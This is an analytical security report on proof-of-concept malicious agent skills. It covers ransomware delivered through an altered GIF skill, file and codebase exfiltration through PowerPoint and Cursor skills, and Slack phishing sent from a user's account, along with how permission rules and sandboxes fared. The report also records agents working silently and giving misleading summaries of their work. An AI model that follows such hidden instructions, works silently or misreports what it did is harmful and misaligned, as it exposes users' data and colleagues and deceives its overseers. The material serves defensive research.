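# Proof-of-Concept Malicious Skills Against Commercial Coding and Assistant Agents

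## What is an agent skill, and what can it do once installed?

An agent skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent loads to do a particular kind of task, such as editing slides or filling in PDF forms. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, launched the format on 16 October 2025 and described its design in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*. Skills are used by coding agents such as Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which read and edit code and run commands on a developer's machine. Assistant agents such as Claude Cowork, which do general office work on a user's files and accounts, also use them. A skill is mostly plain text, so anyone can write one and share it.

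A malicious skill is one that somebody built or altered to act against the person who installs it. Criminals have published some, but this report covers proof-of-concept skills, which researchers build to show that an attack is possible and then write up. Since October 2025, researchers have used them to make commercial agents run ransomware, send files to outsiders and execute commands the user did not expect. What each attack could achieve depended heavily on how the agent loads skills and what it may do without asking.

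### What the folder holds and when the agent reads it

A skill is a folder that must contain a file called SKILL.md. The file opens with a short header, the frontmatter, giving the skill's name (at most 64 characters) and a description of what it does and when to use it (at most 1,024 characters). The body follows the header and contains the instructions. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the text of the open standard, sets no rules for how authors write the body. The folder can also hold scripts for the agent to run, reference documents for it to read, assets such as templates and images, and any other files the author wants to include.

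An agent does not read all of this at once. A language model works from its context, the text it has before it when it produces its next output, and room there is limited. Agents therefore load a skill in stages. Suppose a user has installed a skill for editing slides, which contains a SKILL.md, a separate document about charts and a script that checks the finished deck for errors. Loading then goes like this:

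1. When the session starts, the agent places the name and description of every installed skill in the model's context. For the slide skill this might be a sentence about editing presentations, with a note to use it when someone mentions slides or a deck. Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, the company's technical overview, puts the cost at about 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill, so a user can install many at little cost.
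2. The user asks for a new title on the third slide. The request fits the description, and the agent reads the body of SKILL.md into the context.
3. The body mentions the document about charts. A change of title has nothing to do with charts, so the agent leaves that file alone. Had the user asked for a new bar chart, the agent would have opened it.
4. The body tells the model to run the checking script after each edit. The agent runs it, and the script's output enters the context. The script's code does not.

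Anthropic's engineers had practical reasons for the last step. Sorting a list or extracting form fields with a program takes less compute and is more predictable than having a model generate the answer word by word, and leaving the code out of the context saves space. But it also means that a model can run a bundled script without reading any of it. Its only information about the script is then the file name, the description in SKILL.md, and whatever the script prints.

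Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* describes in detail how Claude Code handles skills, including some features it adds to the common format. A user can call a skill directly by typing a slash and its name. A feature called dynamic context runs commands written in a skill and inserts their output before the model reads the skill. The skill's header can also define hooks, commands that Claude Code runs at set moments, such as before each file edit, from the time someone invokes the skill until the session ends. The body of the skill also stays in the conversation, so instructions loaded for one request remain in the model's context during later ones.

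### How skills reach a machine

Claude Code looks for skills in several places. These are the main ones:

| Source | Where the folder sits | Who gets the skill |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Company | A settings directory that administrators control | Everyone on the machines where the company deploys it |
| Personal | A skills folder in the user's home directory | That user, in every project on the machine |
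| Project | A skills folder inside the project | Anyone who works in that copy of the project |
| Plugin | A skills folder inside an installed plugin | Anyone who has enabled the plugin |

Cowork loads the skills that the user has enabled in their account on claude.ai, Anthropic's web application, rather than those in the personal folder on the user's machine.

Of these sources, the project folder requires the least action from the user. Developers share code as repositories, folders that hold a project's files and their history. Anyone who copies a repository gets everything in it, including any skills. Anthropic recommends that teams commit their skills to the repository so that colleagues receive them automatically. A stranger's repository works the same way. When a developer starts Claude Code in a copied repository, it loads the project skills from the starting directory and every parent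 directory up to the top of the repository. Skills in deeper folders load when the agent first reads or edits a file near them. The developer may have wanted only the code and may not know that the repository contains any skills.

If a project skill has the same name as one that ships with Claude Code, it replaces the original command. A personal skill with that name takes precedence over the project skill, and a company skill takes precedence over both.

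### From one vendor's feature to a shared format

Anthropic published the format as an open standard on 18 December 2025, which allowed other companies to build agents that load the same folders. By August 2026 several major competitors supported it. Vercel, a web-hosting company, helped write a later packaging standard, and its *Introducing Agent Plugins 1.0.0* lists Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot among the products that supported skills packaged that way when the standard launched. *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more* (Hou, Wang and Blount, 2026) lists Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, among the agents that can use Google's own skills.

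That packaging standard is Agent Plugins 1.0. GitHub, AWS, Microsoft, OpenAI, Vercel and Anysphere (the company behind Cursor) published it on 6 August 2026, according to GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026). Google became a core maintainer the same day. The publishers wanted to remove duplicate packaging work. Skills were already portable, but each agent required its own directory layout and manifest (the file that describes a package), so an author who wrote for two agents had to maintain two versions of the packaging.

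An Agent Plugin is a directory with a very short manifest, a folder of skills and a file that lists MCP servers. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect agents to outside tools such as databases. Vendors can add folders for their own features, which other vendors' agents ignore.

The specification covers only packaging. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that it has no installation mechanism, permission model, sandboxing requirements or check on where a plugin came from. They defend these omissions by arguing that a code editor and a managed company platform have different obligations to their users. That division of labour seems fair, but it means that an author can now write a skill once and have it load in several vendors' agents, while the protection around it depends on which agent the user has.

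### Harm through text and harm through code

A malicious skill can do damage in two ways: its text can direct the model, and its scripts can run as ordinary programs.

Harm through text is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions where a model will read them and hopes it will follow them. Attackers have more often hidden these instructions in emails and web pages, where defenders can search for commands in text that should contain only information. Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025), in *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections*, point out that this approach fails for skills because a skill consists entirely of instructions. A malicious line can look much like the useful ones around it, and few people will read a long SKILL.md and every file it refers to. In *Skills for enterprise*, a guide for administrators,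 Anthropic tells reviewers to look for text that directs the model to ignore safety rules, hide actions from the user or behave differently under particular conditions.

Once a script starts, it behaves like any other program. Under Claude Code it has the same network access as other software on the user's computer. The guide for administrators rates bundled scripts a high concern because they "run with full environment access". A model's training to refuse harmful requests can affect whether the agent starts the script, but not what the script does afterwards. A model that has not read the code also has little basis for refusing.

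Many attacks need both written instructions and a script. The script does nothing until something launches it, usually the model following an instruction in SKILL.md. The text only has to make running the script look like a normal part of the job, while the harmful code stays in a file the model doesn't have to open. Other attacks use instructions alone, which can lead an agent to misuse tools it already has. Anthropic advises installing skills only from trusted sources.

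### Approval prompts and auto-approval

A coding agent on a laptop normally runs under the account of the person who started it, with that person's permissions. Its commands can open the files that person can open and connect to the addresses that person's programs can reach.

The main check on this is the approval prompt, in which the agent asks the user before loading a skill or taking an action. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code's Manual mode allows only reading without approval. Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or use the network. If the action is running a bundled script, the user can see the command that launches it but has to open the file to learn what the code does.

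Auto-approval is any setting or earlier choice that lets the agent act without asking again. For example, a user can answer a prompt with "don't ask again" or write a rule that permits a whole class of commands. Such rules can allow more than they appear to. Permission to run any Python command covers every Python script on the machine, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) treats it as practically equivalent to permission to run anything. In October 2025, Schmotz and colleagues found that a "don't ask again" given for ordinary slide editing also covered a harmful script in the same skill.

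A skill can also approve tool use in advance. An optional header field, allowed-tools, lists tools that the agent may use without asking the user. In Claude Code, this approval starts when someone invokes the skill and ends with the user's next message. The user's own rules still override it if they block an action or require the agent to ask first. The approval does not depend on workspace trust, the step in which a user confirms that a folder is safe to work in. Anthropic states that Claude Code applies the field from a project's skills even during a non-interactive run in a folder the user has never trusted, and tells users to review the field before they run the agent in a repository. This default is uncomfortable for anyone who copies code from strangers, because whoever wrote the skill can also approve its use of tools.

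Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a second model that reviews actions before they run and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. Later versions start interactive terminal sessions and sessions in the VS Code editor in auto mode on every plan. Manual mode was the default in older versions, so in a 2025 demonstration a person usually had to approve a skill's actions, which a classifier would now review. Claude Code also has a bypass mode that skips nearly all checks, and Anthropic recommends it only inside isolated containers and virtual machines.

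### What a sandbox changes

Approval determines whether an action runs. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses the action can reach while running. A user can have either without the other.

Claude Code's built-in sandbox is off by default. When a user turns it on, the operating system confines the agent's shell commands and any process they start, including a skill's scripts. These scripts can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any directories the user has added. A connection to a new network address needs approval from the user or, in auto mode, from the classifier. Anthropic notes that the agent's own tools for reading and editing files run outside the sandbox, as do hooks and MCP servers on the user's machine. On Windows, shell commands run unconfined unless the user works inside WSL2, Windows's Linux environment.

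Hosted products run the whole job on a computer other than the user's. Skills that a developer uploads through Anthropic's API run in a container with no network access. On claude.ai, network access ranges from none to full, depending on user and administrator settings. A Claude Code cloud session runs in a virtual machine that Anthropic manages, behind a proxy that by default allows only listed addresses. In these settings a script cannot simply browse the user's laptop, but it may still reach files the user provided for the task. Anthropic warns that any setup that allows outgoing traffic can leak whatever the agent can read, and that an agent with write access to a project can still alter its code.

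## Can an approved skill deliver ransomware?

*From Productivity Boost to Ransomware Nightmare* (2025) describes how Inga Cherny got Claude to run live ransomware through a skill for making animated GIFs. She ran the test for Cato Networks, which sells network security, and published it on 2 December, about seven weeks after Anthropic launched skills.

### The altered GIF skill

Cherny started from Anthropic's own GIF Creator, an open-source skill that makes animated GIFs from whatever the user supplies. It is probably the toolkit for making Slack-friendly GIFs that the software developer Simon Willison tried on launch day in *Claude Skills are awesome, maybe a bigger deal than MCP*. Cherny changed so little that almost everything in her copy was Anthropic's work and still worked.

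The change added one function, which downloaded a script from an outside address and ran it. The function's name suggested a finishing step after the GIF is saved, which is common in image-processing programs, and it used libraries that many ordinary automation scripts use. The ransomware was never in the skill folder, so someone who searched the folder for malware would have found only this function.

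Making the change took little expertise. Axios' *Researchers trick Claude plug-in into deploying ransomware* reports that Cherny asked Claude Code itself where in the skill to put the modification. "Anyone can do it, you don't even have to write the code," she told the outlet. This is good evidence that such an attack takes little effort to prepare, but weaker evidence that Claude will knowingly help with one. Where to call a function after saving a file is a routine programming question, and Axios does not report that Cherny told Claude Code what the function would download.

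Her payload was MedusaLocker, an established criminal ransomware product. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. *#StopRansomware* (2022), a joint advisory from the FBI, CISA, the US Treasury and FinCEN, reports that MedusaLocker's developer appears to supply it to affiliates, who carry out the attacks and keep 55 to 60 percent of each ransom. The affiliates mostly get in through badly secured remote desktop connections, and often through phishing emails. MedusaLocker encrypts files with one key and then encrypts that key with a second, public one, so only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt the files. It also deletes local backups and leaves a ransom note in every folder that contains an encrypted file.

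Cherny's test used the skill, rather than a phishing email, to deliver ransomware. The helper function fetched MedusaLocker inside a controlled environment, where it encrypted the files.

### What the user approved, what Claude reviewed and what ran

Anthropic told Cherny that before a skill runs, Claude asks whether the user wants to run it and warns that "Claude may use instructions, code, or files from this Skill." Cherny also describes a strict mode in which Claude shows the user any new code it has written and waits for approval. A user in that mode may therefore answer several prompts while making one GIF. Cherny writes that the whole attack ran under one approval, by which she seems to mean the initial decision to trust the skill, however many prompts the user answers.

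Accounts differ on how much of the skill Claude itself reviewed. Axios reports that Claude reviewed the skill's visible code before running it but could not see the code that the skill downloaded later. Cherny writes that Claude displayed and approved only the main script. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the format's security problems, argues that the agent had no basis for judging the script because a bundled script's source code never enters the model's context. That claim is too strong, because Claude can run a script without reading it but can also open the file first, and by Axios's account it did review some of the code here.

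Neither Cherny nor Axios makes clear whether Claude read the added function. Cherny uses the word "helper" for both the function inside the skill and the remote script it fetched, and only the remote script was certainly hidden from Claude. Claude either read the function and let through an instruction to download and run outside code, or failed to review the one part of the skill that mattered. Either way, a reviewer could not have learned from the folder what the function would download, because the attacker controls the download and can change it at any time.

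After the approval, the skill did what the user had asked and also started the attack:

1. The main script made the GIF.
2. The added function contacted an outside address and downloaded a script.
3. That script ran as a new process on the same machine and brought in MedusaLocker.
4. MedusaLocker encrypted the files it could reach.

Cherny reports no second prompt, log entry or warning after the first step. Approval prompts cover Claude's actions, such as starting a script, but the script then opens files and network connections without going through Claude. A stricter prompting mode would have added prompts for Claude's actions without covering the script's.

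### The "consent gap" and Anthropic's reply

Cherny disclosed the problem to Anthropic on 30 October 2025, with a reproducible demonstration that included the ransomware example. Anthropic replied that it had designed skills to execute code, and that Claude asks users before running one and shows them the warning. It added that "it is the user's responsibility to only use and execute trusted Skills." The company repeated this answer when Axios asked for comment.

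In her reply, Cherny concedes that running code is integral to skills, but she objects to how far the first act of trust extends. Once trusted, a skill can read and write files, download more code and open outgoing connections without asking again. She calls this a consent gap, meaning that users' approval of what they can see also covers what they can't.

Li and colleagues define the gap more exactly. Let *A* be the set of all actions available to the agent, including file operations, network calls and starting other programs. Let *D* be the subset that the skill declares in its description and optional header fields. The skill receives all of *A* even though the user agreed only to *D*. The gap is *A* \ *D*, every undeclared action the agent could take. For a GIF maker, *D* is reading some images and writing a GIF, so encrypting the user's documents falls in the gap. The cover story affects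 whether someone installs the skill but doesn't change *A*, so a skill that claimed to do something far more sensitive would get the same authority.

They add that the approval carries over into later sessions, applies equally to minor and irreversible actions, and remains valid after the skill's content changes. Cherny's test is mainly relevant to the second of these points. She also describes the permissions as persistent, but her attack needed only a single run.

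The formal version also overstates the gap for Claude Code. Li and colleagues write as though an installed skill can direct the agent to do anything without further confirmation. In Manual mode, Claude Code still asks before running most of the model's commands, including those that a skill told it to issue. The gap Cherny demonstrated is smaller, because it lies inside programs the user has already allowed to start, but it was large enough for ransomware.

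Anthropic's documentation supports the worry about changed content. According to *Use skills in Claude*, when someone on a Team or Enterprise plan edits a skill they have shared with colleagues, the colleagues automatically get the new version the next time they use it. Even a colleague who read every file in the first version will then run the second one unread. But if a skill goes through an organization's review process, everyone stays on the approved version until a reviewer accepts the update. Anthropic already ties approval to a particular version for these skills, which makes it harder to argue that doing so is impractical.

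### What the test does and doesn't establish

The test showed that a user could approve a plausible skill and that everything from the download to the encryption could then happen without the user being asked again. Some accounts of the test claim more than it showed.

Cherny describes no prompt injection, although the Axios headline about researchers tricking Claude's plug-in suggests that somebody persuaded the model to misbehave. The harmful step was in code, and the model started the script, which belonged to the skill. This is harder to defend against in one respect, because a model that ignored every injected instruction would still have been exposed if it ran the script.

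The test also gives no evidence about endpoint protection, the security software that watches a computer for malware. Cherny reports that Claude gave no warning, but does not mention whether any such software was running. It might have helped, because MedusaLocker had been known to the authorities for years, and the FBI, CISA, Treasury and FinCEN recommend antivirus software with real-time detection. But the agencies also describe MedusaLocker killing the processes of well-known security programs and restarting the machine in safe mode to avoid detection, and a criminal could fetch newer malware instead.

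Cherny reported no infection outside her test environment. Li and colleagues list the demonstration under real-world incidents and describe users who approved the skill without expecting what it would do, but those users are hypothetical. Cato Networks' *2026 Cato CTRL Threat Report* (2026) counts the work among the company's top five discoveries of 2025 and presents it as a way "to boost ransomware operations". Ransomware groups could use it that way, but Cherny names none that has. Criminals have since adopted the broader method of disguising malware as a skill. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* reports a campaign running since July 2026, though its payload steals passwords rather than holding files to ransom.

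Cherny warns that one employee who installs and approves one skill could set off a multimillion-dollar incident. She cites an IBM figure of $5.08 million for the average cost of a ransomware attack, which covers ransomware incidents in general. Her test did not measure how far MedusaLocker would have spread from one employee's laptop, which would depend on what that person's account could reach and whether the company kept backups elsewhere. Cherny also argues that a convincing description and a social media post promising productivity would be enough to get a stranger to install the altered copy. This is plausible, but she did not test it.

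### Is this any different from running an untrusted script?

A function that downloads and runs outside code would do the same damage in a Python package or a free image converter as in a skill. In each case, the operating system gives the program its user's permissions, and Cherny did not have to bypass any protection to get them. Anthropic advises users to treat a skill "like installing software" and warns that even a trustworthy skill can become dangerous if something it fetches from outside changes. In its post introducing the format, Anthropic tells people who install skills from less trusted sources to read the bundled files and check for code that connects to unfamiliar network addresses. Anyone who followed that advice would have seen Cherny's function.

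Cherny's own recommendations fit this view. She advises users to apply the same controls to skills as to downloaded programs, run Claude Code in a sandbox or virtual machine with limited permissions, and monitor file writes, new processes and outgoing connections. She told Axios that skills are comparable to PowerShell, Microsoft's scripting tool, which attackers also came to use to deliver malware. Few people would call it a vulnerability that PowerShell runs the scripts it is given.

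The best argument on the other side is that users could reasonably mistake the approval step for a check on the whole skill. They watch an agent display code, ask for approval and carry on, whereas someone who runs a stranger's script from a terminal knows that nothing has checked it. Cherny calls the effect a false sense of safety. The warning doesn't correct it, because "may use instructions, code, or files" is equally true of Anthropic's original GIF Creator and her altered copy, so it doesn't help the user choose between them. The user also asked for a GIF, and the agent decided to launch a program to make one.

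Giving skills this much authority is also a design choice. Li and colleagues compare them with ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023 to 2024. Each plugin ran on its provider's servers and could perform only the operations listed in a manifest, which OpenAI reviewed before publication. A plugin could not run code on the user's laptop. Plugins were also harder to write and could not describe long procedures, and few people adopted them. Skills lack the plugins' protection but are much easier to make and share.

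Anthropic seems right that this is ordinary untrusted code, and Cherny seems right that the prompts encourage people to forget it. It may be more useful to ask what kind of approval would have made a difference. Asking for the same approval more often would not have, because the attack happened inside a process whose actions Claude does not see.

Li and colleagues suggest tying each approval to a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint of the skill's exact contents, so that any edit would require fresh consent. This would catch a colleague's quiet update to a shared skill. It would not have stopped Cherny's attack, because her victim would have approved the altered copy from the start, and the ransomware was never part of that copy. Li and colleagues acknowledge in their survey that the hash would not cover material a skill merely refers to. They also note the burden on users, who would have to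 approve every update unless only substantial changes required new approval.

Their other suggestion fits the GIF case better. A skill would request specific permissions, as an Android app does, and the system would block anything beyond them. A GIF maker that asked to contact the internet and start other programs would give the user reason for suspicion, and one that didn't ask could do neither. *SkillGuard* (2026) describes a working design of this kind. The user can allow a risky operation once, allow it for the session or deny it. Allowing it for the session stops the repeated prompts but keeps the original limits on what the skill can reach, so consent to one kind of action does not become consent to everything. However, the evaluation ran without user prompts and permitted whatever the policy did not expressly forbid, so it is still unknown whether people would answer them sensibly.

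Claude Code's built-in sandbox already provides part of this protection. With it turned on, the user should have seen a prompt about an unfamiliar address while Cherny's skill was making a GIF, and refusing would have stopped the attack before the ransomware arrived. But users have to turn the sandbox on themselves, and MedusaLocker attacks Windows, where the sandbox gives no protection outside WSL2.

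## Can a skill steal a developer's files or misuse connected accounts?

Cherny's ransomware came from outside the skill folder, and Claude only started one script. An attacker who wants to steal data or send messages may not need malware. A coding agent can already read a developer's files, push code to GitHub and, if the user has connected it, post in Slack. The attacker only has to get the agent to use this access to send something to the wrong recipient. Researchers did this with skills in three demonstrations, and the agents continued their assigned tasks.

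### A backup step that uploaded the presentation

Schmotz and colleagues published their demonstration on 24 October 2025, eight days after Anthropic launched skills. They took Anthropic's skill for editing PowerPoint files and added an instruction to run a backup script after each edit. The script, which they put in the skill's folder, sent the presentation to an outside server.

They placed the altered skill in a project and asked Claude Code to change a slide in a sample presentation. The session went like this:

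1. Claude Code asked for permission to use the skill.
2. It asked twice more for permission to run Python commands, which it needed to edit the slide. The researchers chose "Yes, and don't ask again".
3. After the edit, Claude started the backup script without asking, and the script uploaded the file.
4. Claude summed up its work and reported that it had made a backup.

A user watching this would have seen a mention of a backup but not an upload. The summary was wrong, but Claude may not have known, since the paper doesn't establish that Claude read the script.

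Schmotz and colleagues report that the upload code could also go in the skill's own instructions, where the model reads it, instead of in a separate script. They used the script mainly to make Claude Code's on-screen output look less suspicious to the user. This suggests Claude would carry out the upload even when it can read the code, though the paper gives no figures for either version.

It also made no difference whether the added instruction was in the skill's description or in its body. Li and colleagues argue that a reviewer who reads the body closely but skims the header is neglecting the more consequential part, because the description there loads even when nobody uses the skill. The PowerPoint test doesn't show whether an unused skill could steal anything, because the researchers had asked for a slide edit, which used the skill.

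### How "don't ask again" covered the upload

When a user picks "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves a rule and skips the prompt for later commands whose text matches it. According to Anthropic's documentation, a rule can be the start of a command followed by a wildcard, which matches any text. In its example, a user who approves the command that runs a project's tests can save a rule for that command with any options added. The comparison doesn't cover what a script will do once it starts.

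Editing the slide and uploading the file both involved Python commands. Once the researchers had approved Python for the editing, Claude Code usually allowed the upload too. The saved permission must have been broad enough to cover a script the user had never seen run. Users can easily create such a permission by accident. *Claude Code (Part 4)*, a user's walkthrough from January 2026, shows that choosing "don't ask again" once for PowerShell created a rule covering every PowerShell command in the project.

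The permission also outlasts the task. An Anthropic table lists permission for shell commands as permanent in a given project directory, whereas permission to edit files ends with the session. Claude Code normally keeps the shell rule in a settings file for the whole repository and applies it to later sessions there. For a user worried about malicious skills, the shell permission seems like the one that should expire sooner, since a shell command can start a program that edits files and does much more.

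The rule isn't specific to any skill. Suppose a developer working in Manual mode approves all Python commands in March to run their own scripts, then installs a malicious skill in the same project in June. Claude Code may ask whether to use the skill, but the March rule already covers the skill's Python script. Schmotz and colleagues didn't test this sequence, but it follows from how the rules work. The rule would stay in place even if the developer removed the skill.

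Schmotz and colleagues describe the result as a bypass of Claude Code's guardrails. In a narrow sense, Claude Code did what the user had told it to do, but someone who has just watched an agent edit a slide will probably take "don't ask again" to mean slide edits. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the option lists the commands the permission rule would cover, and Claude Code omits the option when the prompt can't show everything the rule would allow. This partly addresses the problem, but the user still has to realize how much a permission for Python allows.

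Users can also list and delete their saved rules. A rule that requires a prompt takes precedence over one that allows the command, so a cautious user can make Claude Code ask before every Python command. That brings back the interruptions that led them to choose "don't ask again."

### What the network limit stopped on claude.ai

Schmotz and colleagues then uploaded the same skill to Claude's web interface, where scripts run on a hosted computer. This time the backup script failed because Claude allowed outgoing connections only to package managers, the services that supply software libraries, and not to the researchers' server. PromptArmor, a security company that has since tested Anthropic's skill scanner, reports that this restriction is the default on all plans and that some plans start with network access switched off.

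The researchers changed the skill so that Claude would add a link to its answer. The link's address contained a password that Claude had found on the last slide of the presentation. If the user had clicked the link, their browser would have sent the address, including the password, to the attacker's server. The network limit would not have prevented this because it applied only to the hosted computer.

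The limit still reduced the user's risk considerably. The attacker could get only what would fit in a web address, and only if the user opened the link, whereas without the limit the attacker could have taken the whole presentation without a click. Schmotz and colleagues note that the address could in theory carry any sensitive data the model had seen while editing. They showed that Claude would produce the link but didn't test whether people would click on it.

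The web test is better evidence of how the model behaves than the Claude Code test, because Claude itself had to put the password into the link and present it to the user. In Claude Code, a script did the uploading, and Claude may never have read it.

### A test-writing skill that published a whole project

The first part of *007*, a series on malicious skills by Mitiga, which sells security monitoring for cloud services and AI, expanded the target from a single file to an entire codebase. The post is undated but refers to December 2025 as three months earlier, which would put it at about March 2026. Mitiga's *Stealing MCP Tokens in Claude Code* (2026), published on 7 May, refers back to the series.

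Mitiga presented its Cursor skill as a way to help developers write tests, the small programs that check whether code still works. The skill's guidance was detailed, and Mitiga thought the tests the agent wrote looked excellent. The skill also included instructions for the agent to work silently and involve the user as little as possible.

Cursor didn't fully comply on the first run. The researchers asked it to help make the instructions quieter, and it added a list of allowed actions. The next run needed fewer interactions. Mitiga doesn't explain whether Cursor enforced that list as a setting or only read it as part of the skill. A setting could have removed approval prompts, whereas text in the skill could only have influenced what the model tried to do.

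Cursor helped Mitiga's researchers with a request for fewer interruptions, which honest developers often make. By Mitiga's own account, the researchers thought of stealing the project only after they had a skill that could run many commands quietly. Mitiga's joke that the agent "co-designed a better attack with us" therefore overstates Cursor's role.

Mitiga added the theft to the skill's "definition of done", a checklist that many software teams use to decide when a task is finished. The checklist required the agent to send the project to an outside repository and confirm that the transfer had worked, so writing good tests was not enough to complete the task. Developers use such lists because agents sometimes declare success too early, and here the required check made the theft more reliable.

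The user had to add the skill to Cursor and tell the agent to follow it. After four interactions, Cursor had written the tests and pushed the entire local project to the attacker's public repository. It had also opened a pull request there, which is a proposal to merge changes and shows their full contents. Cursor then gave the user a neat summary of the work.

In a real company, that could expose more than source code. Li and colleagues say a codebase may contain unreleased features, infrastructure settings and embedded secrets. Secrets seem to be a realistic worry, because Mitiga's later *AI Agent Supply-Chain Malware in Instruction Files* (2026) reports more than 1,230 API keys and login tokens in instruction and configuration files, most of them from public repositories. Someone who stole a private project might find similar keys and use them to get into other systems.

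Mitiga's shorter accounts of the test make it sound more automatic than it was. A June 2026 press release describes the theft as happening "without user prompts", and the original post's closing summary does the same, although that post counts four interactions. Mitiga doesn't say what the user saw or approved in any of them. The result is considerably more worrying if none of them showed the command that pushed the code, because an attentive developer who saw it could have stopped the theft.

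The claim that the theft left no trace also needs qualifying, because the stolen code was in a public pull request signed by Cursor's agent. Mitiga did find Cursor's skill log empty after two runs, which would hamper an investigator who relied on it. A victim would have needed to know where to look for the pull request, and Mitiga expects a real attacker to copy the files and clear the repository quickly.

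Mitiga also imagines an attacker spreading such a skill by listing it in skills.sh, a large public catalog, and using fake accounts to inflate its votes and downloads. Li and colleagues cite Mitiga as having observed coordinated campaigns of this kind, but the campaign in Mitiga's post is hypothetical, and Mitiga's researchers installed the skill themselves.

### A phishing link from the user's own Slack account

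The second part of Mitiga's *007* targeted other people's trust in the user. The researchers connected Claude Code to Slack, the workplace messaging service, so that it could send messages from the user's account. The post shows only the date of an update, 12 November 2026.

Mitiga first tested, without a skill, whether Claude would treat an ordinary message from another employee as an instruction. Claude did, and forwarded the link in the message to their manager. Mitiga considered this a poor method for a real attacker and built a skill instead.

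Mitiga presented the skill as a tool for evaluating product tasks. It drafted the skill with Anthropic's skill for writing new skills, then altered it in a few ways. As in the Cursor test, a definition of done included the harmful step, here sending out a link. Mitiga also told the model that it was working in a safe test environment and encouraged it to act without thinking much. The skill included another way to spread the link in case the agent couldn't message people individually.

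The user only installed the skill and asked Claude to research whether a company was worth buying for $2.1 billion. Claude started the research and wrote the Slack messages at the same time. Five targets received a link disguised as a document, with a friendly note suggesting that the sender was busy with a task. Mitiga reports that Claude did not hesitate.

It is less clear what the user approved along the way. Mitiga warns that people press Enter through one prompt after another, and that Claude Code's bypass mode removes the prompts altogether, but it doesn't say whether the researchers used that mode in the test. How alarming the result is depends heavily on whether they did, because with prompts on, the user might have seen each message before it went out.

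Mitiga compares the attack to business email compromise, in which criminals use a hijacked work account to trick colleagues into sending money or revealing passwords. The comparison is apt because a link from a colleague's real account arouses much less suspicion than one from a stranger. But Mitiga reports only that five messages arrived, not that anyone opened the link. It also warns that a similar skill could spread through an organization in minutes or install itself on other agents like a worm, but it tested neither claim.

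The attack would be hard to spot afterwards. Security software on the laptop doesn't monitor activity inside Slack. Slack offers audit logs only to customers with Enterprise licenses, and these logs omit message text and don't record who clicked a link. The logs can show that an AI agent was using the account, because its requests normally include its name, and a burst of messages from it might stand out.

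Mitiga mainly advises limiting the connection's permissions. A company can create a dedicated Slack app with only the permissions its agent needs and connect Claude to that. If the app can read messages but not send them, a malicious skill can't use it to send phishing links. Mitiga complains that users otherwise have almost no way to narrow an integration's permissions.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code users can write rules for individual tools from a connected service, and organizations can require approval for particular tools in connectors they manage through claude.ai. If that approval requirement is in effect in a session, Claude Code asks the user before every call to those tools, even in auto mode and bypass mode. The user would then have had to approve each Slack message, but might have done so anyway.

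### Why none of this needed a software flaw

Developers want agents to back up files, push code and message colleagues. The researchers didn't have to break into Claude Code, Cursor or Slack, because the agents already had access and the skills gave them an apparent reason to use it. Anthropic's documentation, as quoted in ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks*, warns that a malicious skill can direct Claude to use tools in ways that "don't match the Skill's stated purpose".

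This makes the harmful step hard to recognize from the action alone. A push to the company's repository and a push to an attacker's look almost the same, and so do a report shared with the team and one shared with an outsider. For this reason, Schmotz and colleagues recommend scanning skills with a language model only as a first layer of protection, and expect that an attacker could get past it with harmless-sounding instructions. Li and colleagues similarly note that stolen code leaves through the same network channels the agent uses for legitimate work.

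The recipient is therefore the best clue, and checking it is more likely to work than checking for suspicious wording. The package-manager limit on claude.ai blocked the upload because of where the data was going, and the word "backup" made no difference. This kind of limit would be harder to apply in the other two cases. A developer who uses GitHub can't block GitHub, so a useful limit would have to distinguish one repository from another. The Slack messages went to the user's real colleagues, and the problem was the link in them.

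Rules about commands are a weaker substitute. Anthropic says that a Claude Code rule forbidding pushes catches the usual form of the command but misses others, and that such rules are not a security boundary around a program. Their advantage over instructions to the model is that Claude Code enforces them itself. Mitiga's false assurance about a safe test environment therefore couldn't change what Claude Code permitted, even though it could influence what Claude tried to do.

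### Missing trials and vendor replies

All three demonstrations show that an attack can work, but none measures how often it does. Schmotz and colleagues write that Claude Code "usually" granted the upload permission, which implies several runs, but they give no count. Mitiga reports that Cursor resisted at first and complied after changes to the skill. Mitiga doesn't say how many attempts either of its attacks took.

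The researchers also didn't systematically compare versions of their skills, so we don't know whether the definition of done made a difference, or whether Claude would have sent the Slack messages without the assurance that everything was safe. Mitiga calls the definition of done "the killer", but reports no run without it. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) later introduced a benchmark to measure how susceptible agents are to such attacks.

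Mitiga's work contains little evidence that criminals do the same. Its June 2026 study covered more than 50,000 instruction files, including some that Mitiga had made, and did not measure actual exploitation. Mitiga did report one live case in which an instruction file made an agent send a developer's prompts to an outsider, but held back the details for a later report.

None of the write-ups includes a reply from Anthropic or Anysphere. The closest is Anthropic's answer to Cherny that users are responsible for running only skills they trust. That reasoning seems to apply to the PowerPoint and Slack skills too.

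Mitiga did get an answer about a different attack, in which a malicious software package changed Claude Code's settings to capture login tokens for connected services. Mitiga reported it on 10 April 2026, and two days later Anthropic ruled it out of scope, saying the user had consented at the start and was responsible for knowing the risk. Mitiga accepted that the decision was defensible, since the attacker had to run code on the victim's machine first. The test-writing and Slack skills could work without that step if a user installed them and the agent followed their instructions.

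## Does the sandbox of a hosted assistant stop the theft?

The network limit on claude.ai blocked the upload that Schmotz and colleagues attempted. Claude Cowork, which Anthropic released as a research preview in January 2026, had the same kind of limit. Two days after the launch, PromptArmor showed that a user's file could be sent out of Cowork through an address the limit allowed.

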